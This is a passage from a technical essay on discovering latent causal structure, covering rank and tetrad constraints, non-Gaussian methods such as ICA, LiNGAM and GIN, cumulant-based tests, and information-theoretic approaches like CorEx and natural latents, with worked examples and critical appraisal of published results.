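The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. Numerical skill has an indicator in each group and already accounts for that rank. Nothing else connects the groups, so verbal and spatial skill are independent given numerical skill. If the correlation between verbal and spatial skill were 0.4, the rank would be 2.

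Using a single test in place of each skill gives the wrong answer. Because test scores are noisy, controlling for one numerical test removes only part of the influence of numerical skill, and leaves a covariance of 0.192 − 0.32 × 0.384 = 0.069 between the verbal and the spatial test.

The PC algorithm can run on the latent variables if the rank test replaces ordinary independence tests. Here it returns verbal – numerical – spatial. The edges have no arrowheads because the chain, the reversed chain and the fork imply the same independences.

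Silva and colleagues proved that their procedure is pointwise consistent, which means that its errors become rare as the sample grows for any fixed model that meets the assumptions. The proof does not give a sample size large enough for every such model.

### How many pupils the tests need

Sample covariances never satisfy a tetrad constraint exactly, so a program must decide when a matrix is close enough to low rank. A common test uses canonical correlations, the correlations between the best-matched weighted sums of the variables in A and in B. Their number, leaving out those that are zero, equals the rank. With N cases, p variables in A and q in B, the statistic for "the rank is at most r" is

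$$-\Big(N - \tfrac{p+q+3}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=r+1}^{\min(p,q)} \log(1-\alpha_i^2),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the i-th largest canonical correlation. If the rank really is r, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom.

With 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.5 between verbal and spatial skill, a test at the 5% level correctly rejects rank 1 for the mixed grouping about 92% of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, it does so only about 17% of the time, and reaching 80% would take roughly 750 pupils. When the test fails to reject, FOFC treats the two skills as one. The *FOFC* page in the manual for Tetrad, a causal discovery program, warns that the method is sensitive to highly correlated factors and to weak loadings.

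The opposite error becomes likely when there are many variables. A questionnaire with 50 items has 19,600 triples, and each must pass with all 47 remaining items. If the tests were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of the time, a genuine triple would pass every test only 9% of the time. A stricter threshold for rejection would save more genuine triples, but it would also merge more skills. Very large samples create another problem because the test then detects even trivial departures from the model, such as those caused by two vocabulary tests sharing a few words.

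### Hierarchies, direct links and discrete data

Some latent variables may affect only other latent variables. General intelligence, for example, might influence verbal, numerical, spatial and memory skill, each of which might influence three tests. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang, Low and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that builds such a hierarchy from the bottom up. The algorithm first looks for groups of variables whose covariances with all the others have rank 1. It gives each group a latent parent, then groups the parents in the same way. Because the parents are unobserved, it computes ranks from the measured variables below them. In the example, the covariances between the six verbal and numerical tests and the six spatial and memory tests have rank 1, which points to a single cause above the four skills.

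If the algorithm finds no rank-1 groups, it looks for rank-2 groups, and so on. A set of k latent variables generally needs at least k + 1 children with no other parents, plus k + 1 other neighbours. General intelligence is a single latent variable (k = 1), so it needs four skills below it, for the same reason that Spearman's model needs four tests. The search is greedy and can form wrong groups early on, so a second phase takes groups apart and re-forms them. A third phase checks the links between latent variables.

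Huang and colleagues allow no arrows out of the observed variables. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) drops this restriction, so one test score may affect another, or even a latent variable. When there are no latent variables, ranks and conditional independences give the same information about the graph. The paper's algorithm, RLCD, therefore finds the conditional independences first. It then detects latent variables by searching densely connected groups of variables for ranks lower than those independences can explain.

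They scored each method on how well it recovered the edges among all variables, including latent ones. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. With 10,000 cases, RLCD averaged 0.98 on tree-shaped graphs and 0.80 on graphs with latent variables in general positions, while the best rival scored 0.60 and 0.45. With 2,000 cases, RLCD's scores fell to 0.84 and 0.66. These simulations suited the method, as the relations were linear and the arrow strengths ranged from −10 to 10. FCI scored low (0.38 and 0.28) partly because the scoring counts edges involving latent variables, which FCI never outputs.

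Questionnaire answers are often categories, which linear models fit poorly. Yes-or-no variables are an exception, because the average score can always be written as a linear function of a yes-or-no cause. Wang (2020), in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, notes that the tetrad constraints hold when the latent variable and its indicators are all binary.

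For discrete data more generally, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions*, use the table of joint probabilities in place of the covariance matrix. Suppose we record each actor in the theatre troupe as well, mildly ill or severely ill. If the food was either fine or tainted, the 3 × 3 table for two actors is

$$P(X_1,X_2) = p(\text{fine})\,u_0 v_0^{\top} + p(\text{tainted})\,u_1 v_1^{\top},$$

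where $u_0$ and $v_0$ list the two actors' probabilities of each state after good food, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ list them after bad food. Each term has rank 1, so the table has rank 2. For three or more actors the table becomes a tensor, an array with one dimension per actor, and its rank is the smallest number of such product terms that add up to it.

This rank counts hidden states, not hidden variables, so a rank of 4 could come from one variable with four states or from two yes-or-no variables. It can also be uninformative if the observed variables have too few values. If we had recorded only whether each actor was ill, the 2 × 2 table could not have had a rank above 2, however many hidden states there were. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore assume that every observed variable has more possible values than any latent variable, and that each latent variable has at least three pure indicators.

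### Nonlinear measurements

Covariances can mislead when measurements depend nonlinearly on a latent variable. Suppose arousal L is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Two measurements rise linearly with L, and two others depend on $L^2$, because very low and very high arousal both affect them. L and $L^2$ have zero covariance, so every covariance between the first pair and the second is zero. Tetrad methods would indicate two unrelated causes when there is only one.

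Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, replace the covariance matrix with the cross-Hessian, the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the log-density:

$$H_{A,B} = \frac{\partial^2 \log p(a,b)}{\partial a\,\partial b^{\top}}.$$

If A and B are independent, $\log p(a,b)$ is a function of a plus a function of b, and all these derivatives are zero. If A and B are dependent only because of latent variables Z, then

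$$H_{A,B} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(s_A(a,Z),\, s_B(b,Z) \mid a,b\big), \qquad s_A(a,z) = \nabla_a \log p(a \mid z),$$

with $s_B$ defined in the same way. The method then needs its main assumption, that these derivatives are affine in z, meaning that $s_A(a,z) = u_A(a) + V_A(a)\,z$ and likewise for B. Substituting this in gives

$$H_{A,B} = V_A(a)\,\operatorname{Cov}(Z \mid a,b)\,V_B(b)^{\top}.$$

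This has the same form as the linear result, so the rank is at most the number of variables in Z. It equals that number if Z still varies in every direction once we know a and b, and each group responds to every direction of Z. For Gaussian data, the cross-Hessian and the covariance matrix have the same rank.

The affine assumption permits some nonlinear measurements, such as $X = \exp(\lambda Z + \varepsilon)$ with Gaussian noise, but this model becomes linear after taking logarithms, and the paper's layered example also becomes linear after a change of scale. For the common form $X = f(Z) + \varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative is $(f(z) - x)/\sigma^2$, which is affine in z only if f is a straight line. Li and colleagues therefore also bound the error when the assumption holds only approximately. The bound shrinks when the observed variables restrict Z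 to a narrow range, since most curves are nearly straight over a short enough range.

The method estimates the cross-Hessian by smoothing the data into a density and differentiating it twice. It repeats the calculation on resampled data to see how much the result varies by chance, and uses that variation to set a threshold, which must also be at least a preset fraction of the largest singular value. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so the method estimates it by counting those above the threshold. It does this at several points and takes the most common rank. The theory does not prove that the resampling step yields the right rank, and estimating second derivatives of a density becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

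In simulations, they used the cross-Hessian in FOFC and then in a PC-style search. Each measurement was a nonlinear function of one latent variable, such as its sine or hyperbolic tangent, with noise added, so the affine assumption did not hold exactly. With four latent variables, the F1 score for the latent graph averaged 0.962, against 0.502 for the best competing method. With ten, the scores were 0.923 and 0.163. The method is sensitive to noise, as the bound suggests. With 3,000 cases, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.15 to 1 cut the F1 score from 0.96 to 0.54.

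The test on real data is less convincing. Li and colleagues chose 14 monthly US financial series to represent interest rates, credit, exchange rates and the stock market. Their method found four matching groups. It linked interest rates to credit and exchange rates, and linked credit and exchange rates to the stock market. But some series are calculated from others. One credit series is the yield on Baa-rated corporate bonds minus the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, and both yields are also in the data. These series therefore aren't pure indicators, and the overlap would link credit to interest rates whatever the economy was doing.

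### Selection that looks like a factor

Selection can also produce low rank without a common cause. Suppose four skills are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1, and a school admits only applicants whose total is above average. Among those admitted, every pair of skills has a correlation of −0.19, so all three tetrad products are equal. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call this the inverse tetrad structure in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*. Each skill is a multiple of the total plus a remainder that is independent of the total. Selecting on the total changes the total's variance but not the remainders, so the covariance of each pair of skills changes by an amount proportional to the product of the two skills' multiples.

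Ranks cannot distinguish this selection from a common cause, but the signs of the covariances sometimes can. In a one-factor model, the product $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{13}\sigma_{23}$ equals $(\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3)^2$, so it cannot be negative, but here it is negative. This check fails if the selection favours extremes. For example, if a study recruits only people whose total is more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction, every correlation is +0.28 and the covariances are exactly those of a general factor with equal loadings.

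Dai and colleagues extend the t-separation rule to data after selection. Suppose there are k selection rules, each of which depends on a weighted sum of variables, possibly with noise. Add these sums to the graph as a set Y. Then, again barring coincidences,

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{A,B}) = \min\big(|C| + |D|\big) - k,$$

where the minimum is over pairs (C, D) that t-separate $A \cup Y$ from $B \cup Y$. In the school example, the total has to be in both C and D, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In some larger graphs, selection produces combinations of ranks that no graph without selection could, so the two explanations are not always confusable. Nobody has yet characterised all the cases in which they are.

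If selection acts only on the latent variables and we know which indicators belong to which, these ranks show which latent variables are independent, given others, in the selected data. We can then run FCI on the latent variables. Dai and colleagues tried this on World Values Survey answers from Canada, China and Germany, with up to 13 latent variables for each country. In all three countries, the result suggested that social trust affects who enters the data, perhaps because trusting people are more willing to answer surveys. This explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues couldn't check it because they had no data on people who declined.

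### Are factors real causes?

Factor analysis, the standard way to fit models like Spearman's, cannot distinguish verbal and spatial skill from rotated mixtures of the two. If the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix is $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Replacing $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda R$ for any rotation matrix $R$ leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Analysts usually pick a rotation that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, which makes the factors easier to name but gives no evidence that they are causes.

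Ranks give a better reason to prefer some loadings to others. In the two-skill example, we could replace spatial skill with a new factor B that is uncorrelated with verbal skill. In this rotated graph, the spatial tests depend on both verbal skill and B. With two spatial tests, it implies the same ranks as the original graph. Suppose we add a third spatial test, with a loading of 0.5 in the original graph. In the rotated graph, the three spatial tests have loadings of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 on verbal skill, and 0.61, 0.52 and 0.43 on B. The ratio between the two loadings is the same for every test. A single spatial skill explains this, but it would be a coincidence in the rotated graph, so rank faithfulness rules that graph out. In *Generalized Measurement Models*, Silva and Scheines (2005) prove that their algorithm can identify some hidden common causes under explicit assumptions, which they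 consider sometimes weaker than those social scientists make in practice.

A deeper objection is that even perfect tetrads do not require one cause. Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist who disputed Spearman's conclusion, argued in 1916 that the mind might instead have a great many independent elements, later known as bonds, with each test drawing on a random sample of them. Suppose the four tests draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the bonds, and all bonds count equally. The first two tests then share about 0.81 × 0.64 of the bonds, and their correlation is

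$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.64}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.64}} = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

This figure matches Spearman's model, as do the other five correlations. With 10,000 bonds, chance differences in overlap would typically shift each correlation by only 0.003 to 0.006, too little to detect in a study of 1,000 pupils. The rank is strictly 2, but the random sampling brings it so close to 1 that no realistic test could detect the difference.

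One reply is that, in the bonds model, a pupil's total strength across all the bonds is very like Spearman's factor. Apart from the same small chance differences, the four scores are uncorrelated given this total, and each test's correlation with it equals the loading in Spearman's model. The total would therefore predict scores as well as general intelligence does. But it would not be a single thing that a teacher could change, because a course that strengthened some of the bonds would raise scores only on the tests that use them.

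Mutualism is harder to answer because it matches a one-factor model when all abilities help each other equally, and can mimic several factors when they help each other to different degrees. Suppose each ability's level is the sum of its own independent resources and a fraction of every other ability's level. The fraction is 0.3 between vocabulary and word recall and between arithmetic and picture puzzles, and 0.1 for all other pairs. The correlations are then 0.63 within the two pairs and 0.43 between them, so the three tetrad products are 0.398, 0.186 and 0.186. Someone using a tetrad test would conclude that there are two underlying skills with a correlation of 0.68, even though neither skill exists.

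Defenders of factors can argue that this depends on symmetry. If abilities helped each other in an irregular pattern, the tetrad constraints would usually fail, so most versions of mutualism become unlikely when the constraints hold across many tests. This argument assumes that nothing makes symmetric patterns likely, but related abilities may well help each other to similar degrees.

Interventions would be better evidence. In the mutualism example, each point a course adds to vocabulary eventually raises word recall by 0.34 points and the other two abilities by 0.19. If verbal skill is instead a real common cause and the course teaches only vocabulary, the other scores should not change. But it is hard to know whether a course teaches only vocabulary, and one that improved verbal skill itself would raise word recall too.

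Both accounts may be partly right. Dong and colleagues ran RLCD on about 20,000 people's answers to a 50-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits. Most items for the same trait clustered under the same latent variables, but the resulting graph also had direct arrows between some items, as network theories of personality predict. Dong and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two views. However, RLCD cannot represent feedback loops, so it could not have found abilities or traits that strengthen each other. Dai and colleagues later analysed the same questionnaire while allowing for selection, and found signs that agreeableness had affected who answered it.

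## What non-Gaussian data add

Verbal skill V and spatial skill S fit the covariances no better than rotated mixtures of the two do, so choosing between the skills and the mixtures required an extra assumption, rank faithfulness. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but non-Gaussian data contain more information.

Suppose V and S are independent, each is uniform between −1 and 1, and we can record both. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. The earlier mixtures, $A = (V+S)/\sqrt{2}$ and $B = (V-S)/\sqrt{2}$, fill the same square turned by 45 degrees. A and B have zero correlation, but they are dependent. If A takes its largest value, $\sqrt{2}$, both skills must be 1, so B must be 0, whereas B can be anything from $-\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{2}$ if A is 0. The dependence shows up in the squares of A and B, which have a correlation of −0.43.

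If V and S were Gaussian with equal variance, the points would form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) present in *Independent Component Analysis*, uses this difference to undo mixing. It assumes that the recorded variables are $x = Ms$, where the sources s are independent and M is an unknown mixing matrix. A common procedure has two steps:

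1. Transform the data so that the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only a rotation then remains unknown.
2. Search for the rotation that makes the components as far from Gaussian as possible.

The second step works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for V and S and −0.6 for A and B.

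ICA cannot determine the order of the sources or their scale, including their sign. These ambiguities are harmless because they amount to renaming a variable or changing its units. ICA also requires that at most one source be Gaussian. If two independent Gaussian sources are scaled to equal variance, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the data cannot identify the original pair.

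Adams (2024), in *Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables*, explains the result through cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The second cumulant is the variance, and the third measures skew. The Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants are all zero from the third onwards. The covariance matrix is a sum of one term per source, and it can be split into such terms in infinitely many ways. The table of third cumulants is also a sum of one term per source, but it can be split in only one way if all the sources are skewed.

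In real test scores, each test also has its own noise, so four tests that measure two skills have six sources. This is overcomplete ICA, with more sources than recorded variables. Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* that M is still identifiable up to the order and scale of its columns, as long as no two columns are proportional. But in practice the fitting algorithms often converge to poor solutions, which is why many methods are designed to avoid overcomplete ICA.

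### Orienting arrows with LiNGAM

In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues applied the same idea to causal graphs with the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM. In this model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. The noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes.

Suppose Y = X + ε, where X and ε are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If we regress Y on X, the residual is ε, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 1/2 and the residual is

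$$X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - \varepsilon).$$

Y is the sum of X and ε, and this residual is half their difference, so plotting the residual against Y gives a stretched version of the diamond. Y and the residual are uncorrelated, as a least-squares predictor and its residual always are, but they are dependent. Only regression in the true direction leaves a residual that is independent of the predictor. Ni derives the general case from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, under which two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

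With more variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM regresses the others on each variable in turn and picks one that is independent of the residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats. In the chain X → Y → W, this orients both arrows and identifies the effect of X on W, which Gaussian data cannot determine.

A hidden common cause breaks the argument. Let X = H + ε_X and Y = H + ε_Y, with no arrow between X and Y and with all three sources uniform as before. Regressing Y on X leaves

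$$Y - \tfrac{1}{2}X = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \varepsilon_Y - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_X,$$

which shares both H and ε_X with X. By symmetry, the other direction fails too. A program that simply picks the direction with the less dependent residual will therefore draw a false arrow. A later method, repetitive causal discovery, uses residuals to flag such pairs as confounded.

Even a perfect estimate of the mixing matrix would leave something open. Suppose H also affects Y when X causes Y:

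$$X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + cH + \varepsilon_Y = (b+c)H + b\,\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Two sources reach both variables, one with a ratio of b + c and the other b. We cannot tell which is the hidden cause and which is X's own noise, so the effect of X on Y could be either b or b + c. We do know that X affects Y and not the reverse, because one source reaches Y alone and none reaches X alone. In larger graphs, swapping two sources in this way can also add an arrow. In such cases, Cai and Hara (2026), in *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants*, choose the graph with the fewest arrows, because the denser graph fits only if its coefficients match exactly.

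### Cancelling a latent variable

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, extend the residual test to variables that nobody recorded. Take two groups of observed variables, **Y** and **Z**, and find weights ω, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of **Y** uncorrelated with every variable in **Z**:

$$\omega^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Z}^{\top}] = 0.$$

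The generalized independent noise (GIN) condition holds if $\omega^{\top}\mathbf{Y}$ is also independent of **Z**.

For example, suppose general intelligence L affects vocabulary, word recall and arithmetic with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Put the first two tests in **Y** and arithmetic in **Z**. Their covariances with arithmetic are 0.63 and 0.56, a ratio of 1.125, so we subtract 1.125 times word recall from vocabulary:

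$$(0.9L + \varepsilon_1) - 1.125\,(0.8L + \varepsilon_2) = \varepsilon_1 - 1.125\,\varepsilon_2.$$

L has cancelled, although we never observed it or knew its loadings. The remainder is independent of arithmetic, so GIN holds. If vocabulary also directly affected arithmetic, we could still find weights that made the correlation zero, but the remainder and arithmetic would both contain ε₁ and would be dependent. With Gaussian data the test would pass in both cases, because zero correlation would guarantee independence.

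The same test can determine the direction of an arrow between two latent variables. Suppose verbal skill V affects numerical skill N, with N = 0.5V + η, and both skills have variance 1. Vocabulary and word recall measure V, arithmetic and algebra measure N, and every loading is 1. Finding the arrow's direction here takes two tests.

- **Using word recall as Z:** arithmetic minus half of vocabulary leaves η and the noise of those two tests. Word recall contains only V and its own noise, so the two are independent and GIN holds.
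- **Using algebra as Z:** vocabulary minus half of arithmetic leaves 0.75V − 0.5η plus noise. Algebra contains 0.5V + η. The correlation is zero, but V and η appear in both, so GIN fails.

Only the direction from verbal to numerical skill passes the test. This is the LiNGAM argument again, but it uses a second indicator of each skill because the skills themselves are hidden. The argument assumes that no other latent variable affects both skills. Rank constraints gave only undirected edges between skills.

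The full algorithm first groups the observed variables by their latent causes, then repeatedly finds the earliest latent variable among those that remain. It needs two pure indicators for each latent variable, whereas tetrad methods need three. In simulations with two latent variables and two indicators each, the algorithm found both latent variables in all 30 datasets, while FOFC found neither in any of them. With four latent variables, the algorithm made errors in 4 of 10 datasets with 500 cases each and in 1 of 10 with 2,000.

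Xie and colleagues also analysed 28 observed variables from a study of burnout among teachers. Several groups the algorithm found matched known concepts, such as classroom climate and peer support. But it attributed one group of three observed variables to three latent variables, although its assumptions require at least six observed variables for three latent ones.

### Counting hidden causes with cumulants

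GIN needs several indicators of each latent variable. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) works with only two observed variables. It uses joint cumulants $C_{a,b}(X,Y)$, in which $X$ appears $a$ times and $Y$ appears $b$ times. For variables with mean zero, $C_{2,1}(X,Y)$ is the average of $X^2Y$.

Start with no hidden causes. Let Y = 0.5X + ε, and let X and ε both have a third cumulant of 2, as exponential noise with variance 1 does. Arrange the third-order cumulants in a matrix with X first, and then in another with Y first:

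$$\begin{pmatrix} C_{3,0}(X,Y) & C_{2,1}(X,Y) \\ C_{2,1}(X,Y) & C_{1,2}(X,Y)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} C_{3,0}(Y,X) & C_{2,1}(Y,X) \\ C_{2,1}(Y,X) & C_{1,2}(Y,X)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2, so X causes Y.

To see why, consider a source that affects X with strength α and Y with strength β. It adds $\alpha^a\beta^b$ times its own cumulant to $C_{a,b}(X,Y)$. This contributes a rank-1 matrix, but since every entry has a at least 1, the contribution disappears if α is zero. The rank therefore counts the sources that reach whichever variable comes first. With m hidden common causes and a matrix of size m + 2, the ranks are as follows:

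| Relation | Rank with X first | Rank with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | m + 1 | m + 2 |
| Y → X | m + 2 | m + 1 |
| No arrow | m + 1 | m + 1 |

We don't need to know m in advance. We enlarge both matrices until at least one no longer has full rank, and m is then the smaller rank minus one. Two hidden causes count as one if they affect X and Y in the same ratio. *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (Schkoda, Robeva and Drton, 2024) had already shown that related matrices, which combine cumulants of several orders, reveal both the number of hidden causes and the direction.

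Because estimated ranks are unreliable, Chen and colleagues choose the causal direction by comparing determinants. The matrix with the cause first should have a determinant of zero. They say this also works when the matrices are larger than necessary, but their own rank result implies that both determinants are then exactly zero. The comparison still usually worked in their simulations, probably because sampling error moves the lower-rank matrix's determinant less far from zero.

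The method found the right direction in every simulated dataset with no hidden cause. With one hidden cause, its accuracy was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the noise distribution and sample size. With two, it was 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for a method based on overcomplete ICA. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 50,000 cases raised average accuracy with two hidden causes only from 0.79 to 0.81. All these datasets contained a true arrow, so the scores do not measure how often the method would falsely report one between two variables that share only hidden causes.

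### Letting observed and latent variables interact

The GIN algorithm does not allow arrows between observed variables. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (Cai, Gao and Hara, 2025) presents a method that uses cumulants to allow them, although each observed variable must have exactly one latent parent and cannot affect a latent variable. For one structure, the method recovered both the latent graph and the causal order of the observed variables in 53 of 100 datasets with 1,000 cases each, and in 93 of 100 with 16,000. For a harder structure, it recovered both in 10 datasets at the smaller size and 58 at the larger. The 2020 GIN algorithm never recovered both for either structure.

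The algorithm in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observed Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also allows observed variables to affect latent ones. It performed well on every structure in its synthetic tests, according to *Making the invisible visible in causality* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the lead author's university. But the algorithm needs enough pure indicators for each latent variable. When Dai and colleagues ran it on graphs that could break this requirement, it got more than half of the edges wrong, even with error-free test results as input.

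Dai and colleagues drop such requirements and allow feedback loops as well. They ask which graphs cannot be told apart using any linear non-Gaussian data. With three observed and two latent variables, 480,640 graphs remain after removing those with redundant latent variables. These fall into 783 classes, and data can identify the class but not which graph within it is correct. Their algorithm, glvLiNG, returns the whole class, but its guarantee assumes that overcomplete ICA gives a perfect answer. In simulations with finite samples, it did better than older methods on dense graphs and worse on sparse ones.

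Real data rarely offer a way to check the results. Dai and colleagues applied glvLiNG to the daily returns of 14 Hong Kong companies from 2000 to mid-2005, and it identified major banks as the central causes. Chen and colleagues also studied 14 Hong Kong stocks, from 2000 to 2025, and their method put energy and materials companies first. Both could be right because the periods differ, but neither analysis had a known answer to compare with.

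Cai and Hara ran a better test by hiding variables that had been recorded. They took protein measurements from 7,467 human immune cells, removed two proteins known to influence the others, and analysed four of the rest. Their method recovered all the arrows among those four in a reference network based on biological knowledge, but added one extra arrow among them. It also inferred too many arrows from the hidden variables.

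### The costs

These methods need far more data when noise is nearly Gaussian. Suppose again that Y = X + ε, and that X and ε have equal variance and the same slight skew. One way to reject the wrong direction is to check whether Y correlates with the square of the residual from regressing X on Y. This correlation is about half the skewness. Detecting it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes roughly 140 cases if the skewness is 0.5, but more than 3,000 if it is 0.1. Simulations rarely test noise this close to Gaussian. For example, both papers by Cai and Hara's group used log-normal noise with a skewness of about 3.7.

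Estimating high-order cumulants also takes a lot of data. The matrices of Chen and colleagues use third-order cumulants when there is no hidden cause, fifth-order when there is one and seventh-order when there are two. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the sampling variance of an estimated k-th cumulant is about k!/n, where n is the number of cases. Estimating the seventh cumulant as precisely as the third therefore takes 840 times as many cases. Estimates from heavy-tailed data are even less precise, because a few extreme cases can dominate them. Cai and Hara ran simulations with up to a million cases, and they warn that accuracy can suffer when samples are small or noisy.

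Most of the guarantees also assume linear relations, and data can be non-Gaussian without being linear. If a test is so easy that many pupils get full marks, the scores will be skewed, but the ceiling makes them a nonlinear function of skill. Questionnaire answers on a five-point scale have a similar problem. Ni points out that discrete variables are also non-Gaussian, but that LiNGAM's conclusions depend on the data being a linear mixture of independent noises.

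Nonlinearity can also look like a hidden cause. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = X² + ε, the best straight line has a slope of zero whether we regress Y on X or X on Y, and in both cases the residual is dependent on the predictor. A program that treats two failed residual tests as a sign of confounding would report a hidden variable that doesn't exist. Allowing arbitrary curves does not easily fix this, because independence alone then no longer identifies the sources.

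## Shared information and concepts that different observers agree on

Covariance ranks and cumulants are easiest to interpret when relations are linear. Information theory measures dependence of any form. It also suggests a new reason to prefer a latent variable, which is that other observers of the same data would have to find it too.

The basic quantity is entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, which measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a constant has none. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know Y. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

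$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

In the theatre troupe, each actor's health has 0.66 bits of entropy per night and the two together have 1.26, so they share 0.06 bits. Total correlation extends this to any number of variables:

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when all the variables are independent. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) includes a toy dataset in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each with equal probability, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Each word has 2 bits of entropy, but the three together have only 4, one for the topic and one for each choice. The total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, or 6 − 4 = 2 bits. Given the topic, it is zero because the words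 are then independent.

### Latent variables that explain total correlation

Correlation Explanation, or CorEx, turns this into a search. As Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) describe in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, it looks for a latent variable Y that removes as much total correlation as possible, which means maximising

$$TC(X) - TC(X \mid Y) = \sum_i I(X_i;Y) - I(X;Y).$$

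The right-hand side sums the information Y carries about each observed variable, then subtracts the information Y carries about all of them together. The topic carries 1 bit about each of the three words and 1 bit about the three combined, so the right-hand side equals 3 − 1 = 2, the maximum.

With several latent variables, CorEx also has to decide which observed variables belong to which. It works as follows:

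1. Start with random values for the latent variables and random weights between them and the observed variables.
2. Estimate how each latent variable relates to each observed variable separately.
3. Shift each observed variable's weight towards the latent variable that carries the most information about it.
4. Recalculate the latent values for each case by combining the evidence from the observed variables, as if they were independent given the latent variable.
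5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results settle.

CorEx does not require the full joint distribution, so its computation grows only linearly with the number of observed variables. If it is given more latent variables than necessary, the extra ones end up with no variables assigned to them. Running CorEx again on the latent variables produces a hierarchy. The search guarantees only a local optimum, so it may miss the best solution.

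Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on about 10,000 people's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. It sorted the items into five groups that matched the five traits exactly. The rival methods all made mistakes, even though they were given the number of groups. In another test, on 4,170 genetic markers from 952 people, one latent variable picked out people from Oceania perfectly and another matched sex almost perfectly, although the program was given no information about either.

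The questionnaire result is weaker evidence for five underlying causes than it looks, because the designers wrote the items to fall into five groups and CorEx recovered those groups. Ver Steeg and Galstyan also assume that every correlation has a common cause, which ignores correlations produced by selection or by direct influence between the observed variables.

CorEx constructs its latent variables from the data, so they need not be causes of anything. In *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg (2017) says they can be treated as if they were causes when the observed variables are independent given the latent variables and the latent variables are independent of one another. The data then have the same distribution as if the latent variables had generated them. This doesn't establish that they did, because different causal structures can produce the same distribution,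 as in the troupe example.

Even this condition does not single out the topic in the toy dataset. Let Y be the first word. Y reveals the topic, so the other two words are independent given Y, and the first word is constant given Y. No total correlation remains after conditioning on Y, and the first word scores 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, the same as the topic. CorEx avoids this answer only if we limit Y to two values, and in a real dataset we would rarely know the right limit.

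### Natural latents

Someone who sees any one of the three words can work out the topic, but someone who sees only the second cannot tell whether the first was "cat" or "dog". Total correlation does not measure this advantage of the topic over the first word.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, build a theory on this difference. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain it with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. Two conditions matter:

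- **mediation**, which holds if the observed variables are independent given the latent variable
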